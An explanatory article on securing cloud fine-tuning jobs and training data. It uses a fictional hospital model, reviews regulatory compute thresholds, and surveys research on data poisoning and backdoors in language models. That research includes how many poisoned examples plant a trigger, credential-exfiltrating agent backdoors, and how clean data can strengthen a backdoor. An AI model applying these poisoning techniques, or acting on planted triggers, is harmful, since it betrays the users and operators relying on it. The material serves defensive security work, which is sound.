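# Securing fine-tuning pipelines and training datasets in the cloud, compared with full-scale training runs

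## Training runs, fine-tuning jobs and the data behind them

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset, to change how it behaves or fit it to a task. Many organisations do this in rented cloud accounts. They upload thousands of examples, run a job for a few hours, and then use the resulting model. The model they start from comes from a full-scale training run, or pretraining, in which a developer trained it from scratch on a very large body of text over weeks or months. Security rules and budgets mostly focus on these large runs. How much of that protection fine-tuning jobs need depends on what someone could alter or steal during one.

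### From raw text to a tuned model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the scale of pretraining for one Chinese model as 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the specialised chips that do this arithmetic. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

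A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Supervised fine-tuning improves this by training the model on pairs of requests and good answers, with much the same computation as pretraining. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers to a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer takes the place of labels, so anyone who can change it can change the model without altering any training examples.

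*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the making and use of a model into 32 stages. A new stage begins wherever there is a change in who has access, which files are exposed or how those files can be reached. The paper therefore separates supervised fine-tuning, which the people who collect instruction data can corrupt, from preference tuning, which the people who rank answers or train the scoring model can corrupt. The scheme is based on an analysis of earlier literature and isn't supported by incident counts, but it is practical to ask who can reach what at each stage.

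Fine-tuning does not have to change all of a model's weights. LoRA, a widely used method, freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, which is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million that full training would adjust. The learned correction is stored in a small separate file called an adapter, which works only with the exact base model it was trained against. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that no dependency file declares this match and no tool enforces it.

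### How large the later stages can be

Most fine-tuning jobs are small next to pretraining. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that in the project behind the speech model Moshi, no fine-tuning run of the main model used more than one GPU-month, while some pretraining runs used more than five GPU-years. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total. Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) used 5,000 of them, about 0.2%, and extending the model to longer texts used another 119,000.

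Those proportions date from December 2024 and have since changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift among leading developers from ever-larger pretraining towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing model. The proportions also depend on the kind of model, as Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured 1.12 million GPU-hours for the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version. The instruction-following variant took another 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of its total, and the reasoning variant took another 96,561, or 8% of its total. Both shares are slightly low because the base figure already includes one round of supervised fine-tuning.

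The highest figure comes from Cursor, a maker of coding software, which states that 85% of the compute in its 2026 model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor doesn't show how it calculated this figure, and "additional training" may well include continued pretraining on code. If the remaining 15% covers the training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used several times as much compute as Moonshot did to train the original model.

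Few comparable splits are available for the largest developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's, but their "final run" covers pretraining and everything after it. Their figures do show how much compute goes into runs that are never released. At Olmo, experiments and failed runs took 82% of GPU-hours overall and over 91% in every stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one round of supervised fine-tuning that tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The round used almost 37,000 GPU-hours and produced a set of candidate models, most of which are discarded. Each discarded run uses the same data as the chosen one, and its checkpoints may stay in storage long afterwards.

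The label "fine-tuning" on a job ticket is a poor guide to what the job cost or how valuable its weights would be to a thief. For example, a rule that exempts everything after pretraining would have exempted most of Composer 2.5's training.

### One job from bucket to release

Most organisations are at the small end of the range, and a fictional hospital group will serve as their example. Every month it fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 8 billion parameters to sort incoming referral letters by department and urgency. Each job makes three passes over 20,000 letters of about 500 tokens each. An outside contractor labels 4,000 of the letters, and the group's own staff label the rest.

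The three passes come to 30 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the job needs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. With the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, that takes between one and three GPU-hours and costs less than ten dollars. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. The hospital's job uses a tiny fraction of that compute but has nearly all the same parts.

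Each month, an export program puts the letters in a storage bucket, a folder in the cloud provider's storage. Anyone who can write to the bucket can add, delete or reword letters, and so can anyone who controls the export. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a changed routing rule can alter what ends up in a dataset while the source and the training code stay the same.

Labels need separate attention because they come from a contractor, who could tamper with them without any access to the training system. The group itself will load whatever labels the contractor returns. Another script then removes duplicates, splits the text into tokens and sets some letters aside as an evaluation set for testing the model later. If someone tampers with that set too, a bad model can pass. In its guide to protecting AI pipelines, Microsoft describes a model that looks excellent in testing but fails badly on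 one subset of real inputs because an attacker had tainted the validation data.

The base model comes from a public hub, along with anything a previous owner planted in it. The training code is usually a short script on top of large libraries, and it runs inside a container image, a package that bundles the libraries, drivers and system tools the job needs. Few people know everything in such an image. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages behind a reference stack of 48 open-source AI projects. That stack covers serving as well as training, so the hospital's image would hold fewer, but running for three hours instead of three months does not by itself reduce the number of libraries a job needs. They also describe how attackers in early 2026 used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a common AI library, which sent out cloud credentials from the machines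 that installed it.

Job settings are easy to overlook. A small text file lists the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the locations of the dataset and base model. Changing one line can point the job at another dataset without altering the approved one.

During the run, the job writes checkpoints, which are the hardest part of it to check. A reviewer can read a script or compare two versions of a settings file line by line, but nobody can infer how a model will behave by looking at its billions of weights. If the group suspects that someone has swapped a checkpoint, it can't settle the doubt by repeating the job and comparing the files, because two runs of the same procedure on GPUs generally end in slightly different weights even without tampering.

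The last stage is the model registry, a catalogue that stores approved versions and supplies the model to the hospital's live system. Replacing the registered file, or moving the "approved" tag to a different version, puts the wrong model into service without any training. If staff corrections of this month's output are added to next month's letters, as happens in many live systems, errors and tampering can pass from one version of the model into the data for the next.

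### Who secures which part

Cloud customers run such jobs in three main ways. They can rent bare machines and install everything themselves. They can use a managed training platform, which starts the machines, runs the customer's code and stores the results. Or they can send data to a provider's fine-tuning service and get access to a tuned model, often without receiving its weights. The usual division of duties is as follows, though details vary by contract and product.

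| Part | Rented machines | Managed platform | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, separation between customers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and drivers | Customer | Mostly provider | Provider |
| Container image | Customer | Either one | Provider |
| Training code | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Base model | Customer | Customer | Provider |
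| Settings | Customer | Customer | Customer, within a short menu |
| Checkpoints and registry | Customer | Customer, on the provider's storage | Mostly provider |
| Dataset, labels, evaluation set | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The bottom two rows are the same in every arrangement. No provider can know that a letter marked "routine" should have been marked "urgent", and a provider will carry out a command from a stolen account just as it would any other. Under a more managed arrangement, the hospital is no longer responsible for the operating system and perhaps the code, but it remains responsible for its data.

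Security on a managed platform also depends on the customer turning on many of the protections the provider supplies. Microsoft advises users of its platform to isolate the workspace from the public internet, block outgoing traffic except to approved services, hold their own encryption keys, and give programs their own accounts (service identities) instead of using shared passwords in notebooks. It also offers machines with confidential computing, which protects data in memory while the job is using it.

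Customers have to trust a fine-tuning service more, because they cannot inspect the image or the code and often cannot keep a copy of the weights to return to. Cesarano and Monperrus raise a related worry about models behind a provider's interface generally, which is that the provider can replace the model and the customer cannot restore the old one. The provider also has to guard against its customers, who can attack a model's safety training by uploading data to a fine-tuning interface.

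None of the three arrangements is limited to small jobs. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud services, according to Denain and Wu. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from Moonshot's Kimi team that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a reinforcement-learning platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks. This very large tuning effort therefore ran on another firm's service and involved at least three organisations.

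### Tampering, theft and the terms for them

Lists of pipeline risks tend to mix failures of confidentiality with failures of integrity. Microsoft's entry for the training stage, for example, lists both model theft and poisoning. Theft and leakage breach confidentiality because someone reads letters or copies weights without permission, while tampering with the data, the code or the model breaches integrity.

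The hospital's base model is free to download, so a thief gains little from that part of the weights. The letters are more sensitive because they hold patients' details, and a tuned model can memorise some of those details. Encrypting the bucket protects the letters from an outsider who gets at the disks, but it doesn't prevent a contractor from adding false labels. A recorded fingerprint of the dataset reveals later changes but doesn't stop anyone from reading the data. Some measures help a little against both leaks and tampering. Differential privacy, for example, adds controlled noise during training to limit how much any single record can leak or influence the model, but Microsoft warns that a large enough batch of poisoned records can still shift the model.

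Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It can make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that triggers in published attacks have grown from single odd words to long templates, topics and even a change of language, so a search for strange strings will miss many of them. In the hospital's case, the trigger might be the name of one clinic. The model would then label every letter from that clinic "routine", whatever it describes, and label all other letters correctly.

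Poisoning the data is only one way to attack a fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. The most common assumption in the research is that attackers can only add examples to the training data, but some can edit weights directly, publish a tampered adapter for others to download, or upload data through a provider's fine-tuning interface. The paper also distinguishes backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which a tuned model refuses too little or too much in general, without any trigger. Drift can happen without an attacker. In the paper's tests, harmless examples alone sometimes weakened the safety training of instruction-tuned models. Misbehavior in a tuned model is therefore a reason to check for tampering, but it doesn't prove that tampering occurred.

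Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour appears. If the hospital tests 200 urgent letters that name the clinic and the model marks 150 of them "routine", the rate is 75%. If an untampered model marks 10 of the same letters "routine", its rate is 5%, so the attack accounts for about 70 of the 75 percentage points. The rate doesn't cover letters without the trigger, on which a backdoored model can do as well as an untampered one. Whether a contractor with 4,000 letters is a serious risk depends on how many letters an attacker must alter to reach a given rate.

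## How many altered examples it takes to change a model

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack mainly as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, a larger dataset is harder to poison because the attacker must plant more documents. A few early results were reported as counts instead. In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned instruction examples to make T5, a Google language model, treat phrases of their choosing as negative. But nobody had tested how the number of poisoned examples needed changes as the amount of clean data grows.

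Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### The pretraining experiments

The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had recommended as the best use of a fixed compute budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every run with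 three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was crude. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Researchers can measure gibberish in a raw pretrained model, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse. The team measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability, and counted a rise of more than 50 in the presence of the trigger as a successful attack.

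The attack failed with 100 altered documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity in those 250-document runs rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset. The attack worked equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents.

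A set of experiments that needed less compute varied the share of poisoned examples more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, models had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

A model processes its data in batches and updates its weights after each one. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, however, made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison for the attack to work. Poisoned examples would normally be scattered through the data, which spreads them across more updates.

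Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, say in a short summary of the same title that the result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". That is true of the range tested, but DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data was about 57 times the size of the largest dataset used, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

### The fine-tuning experiments

For fine-tuning, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already refuses most harmful requests. They wanted it to keep refusing them unless a trigger followed the request. The training data combined harmless examples, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples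 needed for a given success rate hardly changed.

GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In the German-switching task, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. The researchers could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

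They also fitted a formula to the German-switching runs. With *n* examples in the dataset and *β* of them poisoned,

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*).

Because *β* is in an exponent of an exponent, each extra poisoned example has a large effect at first. Dataset size has very little effect: for 80% success, the formula gives a required *β* only about a sixth higher when *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The paper warns that other formulas could fit the same points, and its constants are rounded, so the formula is more useful for showing the general relationship than for predicting exact counts.

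Other settings mattered more than dataset size. One was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, an attacker needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The one-line settings change described earlier could therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs several-fold.

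The position of the poisoned examples also mattered, and mixing them evenly through the data worked best. When they were all at the start, their effect mostly faded during the clean training that followed. When they were all at the end, 100 or more worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but they did little if it tapered towards zero, as it does in many ordinary training jobs.

### Why a percentage misleads

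Suppose an organisation accepts outside data only if less than 1% of it is bad. The table shows how many bad examples that limit allows, and what share of the data 90 poisoned examples would be. Ninety is the top of the range needed to change GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour in the German-switching task.

| Examples in the dataset | 90 poisoned examples as a share | Bad examples at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
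| 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 100 |
| 20,000 (the hospital group) | 0.45% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,000 |

The same limit on bad examples is strict for the smallest dataset but nearly useless for the largest. It still helps control ordinary labelling errors, whose harm is roughly proportional to their share of the data, but it provides very little assurance against backdoors.

Clean data dilutes a backdoor only weakly, probably because it doesn't contain the trigger. In these experiments, no clean example showed the trigger followed by normal behaviour, so adding more clean examples did nothing to contradict the poisoned ones.

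In the hospital group's 20,000 letters, 250 poisoned ones would be only 1.25% of the dataset and 6.25% of the 4,000 letters that the contractor labels. However, the figure of 250 comes from experiments that planted gibberish in pretraining data, and a dishonest contractor is in a weaker position than the attacker in those experiments. It can change the labels but not the letters, so it needs letters that already name the target clinic. If that clinic sends 2% of all referrals, the dataset holds 400 of its letters, and the contractor would see about 80. The hospital's own staff would label the other 320 correctly, which would directly contradict the false labels. Souly and colleagues never tested that situation, so this contractor could probably achieve less than their counts suggest.

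Someone who can write to the storage bucket can avoid this problem by adding letters that contain an invented phrase no genuine letter would include. The 20,000 genuine letters would then do little to counteract what the model learns from the added ones.

### More complicated behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors were simple, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. They also did not test an attack through realistic post-training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors. In 2026, several groups studied how many examples complex behaviours need, and their answers range from ten to many thousands.

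*PoisonForge* (2026) is at the low end. This benchmark plants a chosen kind of content, such as a year or a place, in a model's answers to one task. In one setting, ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led the models to produce 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poisoned data. The attack succeeded steadily less often as the planted text got longer.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack on an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send out the user's credentials alongside each legitimate command once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least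 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

This replicates the main finding, though with a threshold roughly ten times as high as the one for German-switching. It also suggests that the threshold is not sharp. In one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but the final training losses (the usual measure of how well a run has gone) were almost identical, so a defender watching the loss would have had no warning.

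*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test, in which only the pretraining data was poisoned. The models then went through clean post-training, and the researchers checked whether the resulting agents would run an attacker's script. With a rare string as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset produced the behaviour on 20% of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the figure was 1.4%, even though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the script. The 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more poisoned text than the 250 documents that reliably worked in the gibberish experiment, but it rarely produced this behaviour.

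An ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, worked far better. Poisoning 0.1% of the data gave a success rate of 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion model, although all three were trained on the same amount of text. Bowen and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

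The original pretraining result is harder to interpret because most of its comparisons increased model size and dataset size together. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model's greater susceptibility may offset some of the dilution from its additional clean data. Their fine-tuning experiments provide clearer evidence here because they kept the model fixed and changed only the data.

### Cases in which clean data matters

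Some effects of poisoning do depend on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked one model to write short answers while secretly favouring a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. They removed every visible reference to the subject and fine-tuned other models on what was left. These models still picked up the preference. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which was also 40% poisoned.

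The paper presents this as a contrast with the earlier count results, but the two may be compatible. The preference in this test had no trigger and was meant to appear in all of the model's answers, so every clean example trained the model against it. With a triggered backdoor, most clean examples are irrelevant to the planted behaviour.

Poisoning can also lower a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are fitted constants that changed with model size and length of training. In each comparison, the poisoned and clean models read the same number of tokens, so the share and the amount of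 poisoned data rose together. The experiment therefore shows that damage grows smoothly with poisoning, but not which of the two causes it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

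Their explanation is that each poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name, and that training on the poison alone gives no way to tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach the behaviour to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule that out and leave the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses the idea as

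*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *L* is the fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull back towards the original model, for the task and the trigger respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. Clarke and colleagues chose those constants to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% is not independent support for the theory.

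The formula does explain two other findings. Unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) didn't help, as the German answers disappeared when general instruction examples replaced the clean number lists. The backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned examples in the experiments, even with 100,000 clean ones. In the formula, *c*/*n*ₚ stays large when there is little poison, however much clean data there is.

A small image classifier, which is closer to the hospital's sorting task, behaved similarly. The researchers took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch and labelled them all "7". The classifier learned to call those digits "7" whenever the patch was present, with or without extra clean data. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the same digits, the classifier misread 60.5% of patched digits from classes they had not poisoned, up from 9.8% without the clean pictures.

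All of these results come from small models and poison that the researchers built themselves, and in the language experiments the poison was too weak to do much alone. Even so, if the hospital fine-tuned a test model on only the contractor's suspect letters and saw nothing wrong, that wouldn't show the letters were safe, because the remaining letters are the kind of closely matching data that can bring out a backdoor.

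### Small jobs against large ones

These results undermine the argument that large training runs are safer because their size dilutes the poison. The lowest counts of altered examples come from fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning jobs are easier to poison, because the experiments also differ in model, learning rate and planted behaviour. None of them planted the same behaviour in the same model through both fine-tuning and full-scale training.

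A small dataset has some advantages for the defender. If 250 of the hospital's 20,000 letters are poisoned, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 100 has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one, though they would still have to recognise it. With the same 250 among two million letters, the chance of seeing one is about 1%.

Complicated backdoors are also harder to hide in a small dataset. Pallakonda and colleagues found that backdoors stayed inactive without their trigger mainly when the dataset had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Of the 36 installed backdoors that met this condition, 31 fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned examples therefore has trouble hiding them in a job with 1,500 examples.

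Fine-tuning and full-scale training probably differ more in who can alter the data than in how many altered examples an attack needs. Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in a pretraining dataset. Fewer people usually handle fine-tuning data, but they can often supply hundreds of examples in a single delivery. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route and add that researchers have studied its feasibility much less than that of poisoning the web. The hospital's contractor already has access, but it is uncertain how many false labels would be enough.

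The hospital could measure that itself, since each run costs under ten dollars. It could copy its dataset into an isolated account, create versions with 50, 100, 250 and 500 mislabeled letters from one clinic, if the clinic has that many, and train a model on each version. It would need several runs at each count, because near the threshold the random seed alone can determine the outcome.

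## Deciding how much protection each job needs

If the hospital group measures how many false labels its model can tolerate, it will know how easily someone could tamper with the job, but it will still have to decide how much protection the job needs. It could rank jobs by computing power, assuming that more compute produces a more capable and valuable model. Or it could rank them by the consequences of someone altering or stealing the data or the model. Recent AI laws tend to use computing power, while security guidance tends to use consequences. The two rankings differ most for small jobs that do important work.

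### Rules that count computing power

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. At six operations per parameter per token, the hospital's monthly job takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about seven million times as many as the hospital's job uses. Above that threshold, the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

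Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. If the hospital's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23, roughly the compute used by 170,000 of the hospital's fine-tuning jobs.

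Few companies come near the one-third line. The extra training behind the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 took about 9% as many GPU-hours as training its base model, so an outside company doing the same work would have stayed well below the line. If Cursor's 85% figure means what it seems to mean, the further training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times the original compute, which would put it far above the line.

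California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work out of pretraining. But a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's enormous model doesn't become a frontier developer, because only the compute it used itself counts towards the threshold. The largest developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, which covers tampering as well as theft. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, uses the same threshold.

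In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that came close to covering fine-tuning in general. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report, within 15 days, any deal that could lead to such a customer training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposed text, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes a three-hour fine-tuning job.

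The word "large" limited which models were covered. The department left the technical conditions to later rules, but its definition of a dual-use foundation model starts at tens of billions of parameters, so the hospital's model would probably have been exempt. Providers would have reported the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the customer's security practices. The security questions were about who could access the trained weights and whether anyone had broken in before, not specifically about how the customer protected its training data.

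This proposal now looks dormant. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that officials were aiming for final rules by the end of 2024. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted, two months after President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 lists three main actions for the bureau responsible, and the cloud rule isn't among them, though this omission isn't a formal withdrawal.

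A different federal rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule's main test, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

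The rule applies according to how much capacity a data centre supplies and to whom, so 800 chips used for fine-tuning count the same as 800 used for pretraining. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes one exception based on use, for systems that only recommend commercial products or content. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted that authority.

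The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced. The classification was a direct attempt to tie weight security to training compute. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says it covered unpublished weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models. An unpublished model built on an open one was controlled only if it had received enough additional training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that BIS planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US weights abroad.

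| Rule | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the hospital's job | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, guide for what counts as a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 69,000 | Commission guidelines |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 7 million | Law |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 | 69 million | Law |
| US, export control on unpublished weights | 10^26 | 69 million | Rescinded |
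| US, reports on foreign cloud customers | Left to later rules | Unknown | Proposal, apparently dormant |

Lawmakers chose these thresholds to identify very capable models, and compute is a reasonable first estimate of capability. But it would be a mistake to use them to decide how much security training jobs in general need. The hospital's referral model would get the same protection as a model that writes birthday messages, because both fall below the thresholds.

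### Guidance that starts from consequence

*AI Data Security* (2025) has no size threshold. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this voluntary guidance with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

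The guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Supply chain risks include data and models that are already flawed when they arrive from outside, as well as data that someone alters after it arrives. Maliciously modified data covers poisoning, along with ordinary faults such as duplicates and missing records of origin. Data drift occurs when real inputs gradually change until they no longer resemble the training data. The supply chain needs attention at all six stages in the guidance, from planning a system to monitoring it in use. Poisoning matters from data collection onwards, and drift matters once the model is in use.

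Its ten steps translate fairly directly to the hospital's job.

| Step | For the hospital group | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and record provenance | Record which export or contractor delivery each letter and label came from | Integrity |
| 2. Verify data in storage and transit | Compare the dataset's fingerprint with the recorded one before each job | Integrity |
| 3. Sign trusted versions | Have whoever changes the dataset sign the new version | Integrity |
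| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Check every access request and isolate sensitive processing | Both |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Grade the letters by sensitivity and limit who can open them | Both |
| 6. Encrypt data | Encrypt the letters in storage, in transit and during processing | Confidentiality |
| 7. Store data securely | Use storage with certified encryption modules | Confidentiality |
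| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask names and addresses where the task allows | Confidentiality |
| 9. Delete data securely | Make sure somebody erases drives before reuse | Confidentiality |
| 10. Repeat risk assessments | Review the job as its use and threats change | Both |

Steps 6 to 9 are familiar to most IT departments, and a hospital probably already does much of this for patient records, but none of these steps detects false labels.

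The advice changes little with the size or stage of training. The step on signatures covers fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as other training. The NSA and its partners also recommend cleaning the data before every process that changes a model's parameters. User feedback that goes back into the model needs the same security as training data, so the corrections hospital staff make this month should pass the same checks as the original letters. If the database fails its certificate check when a run starts, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data.

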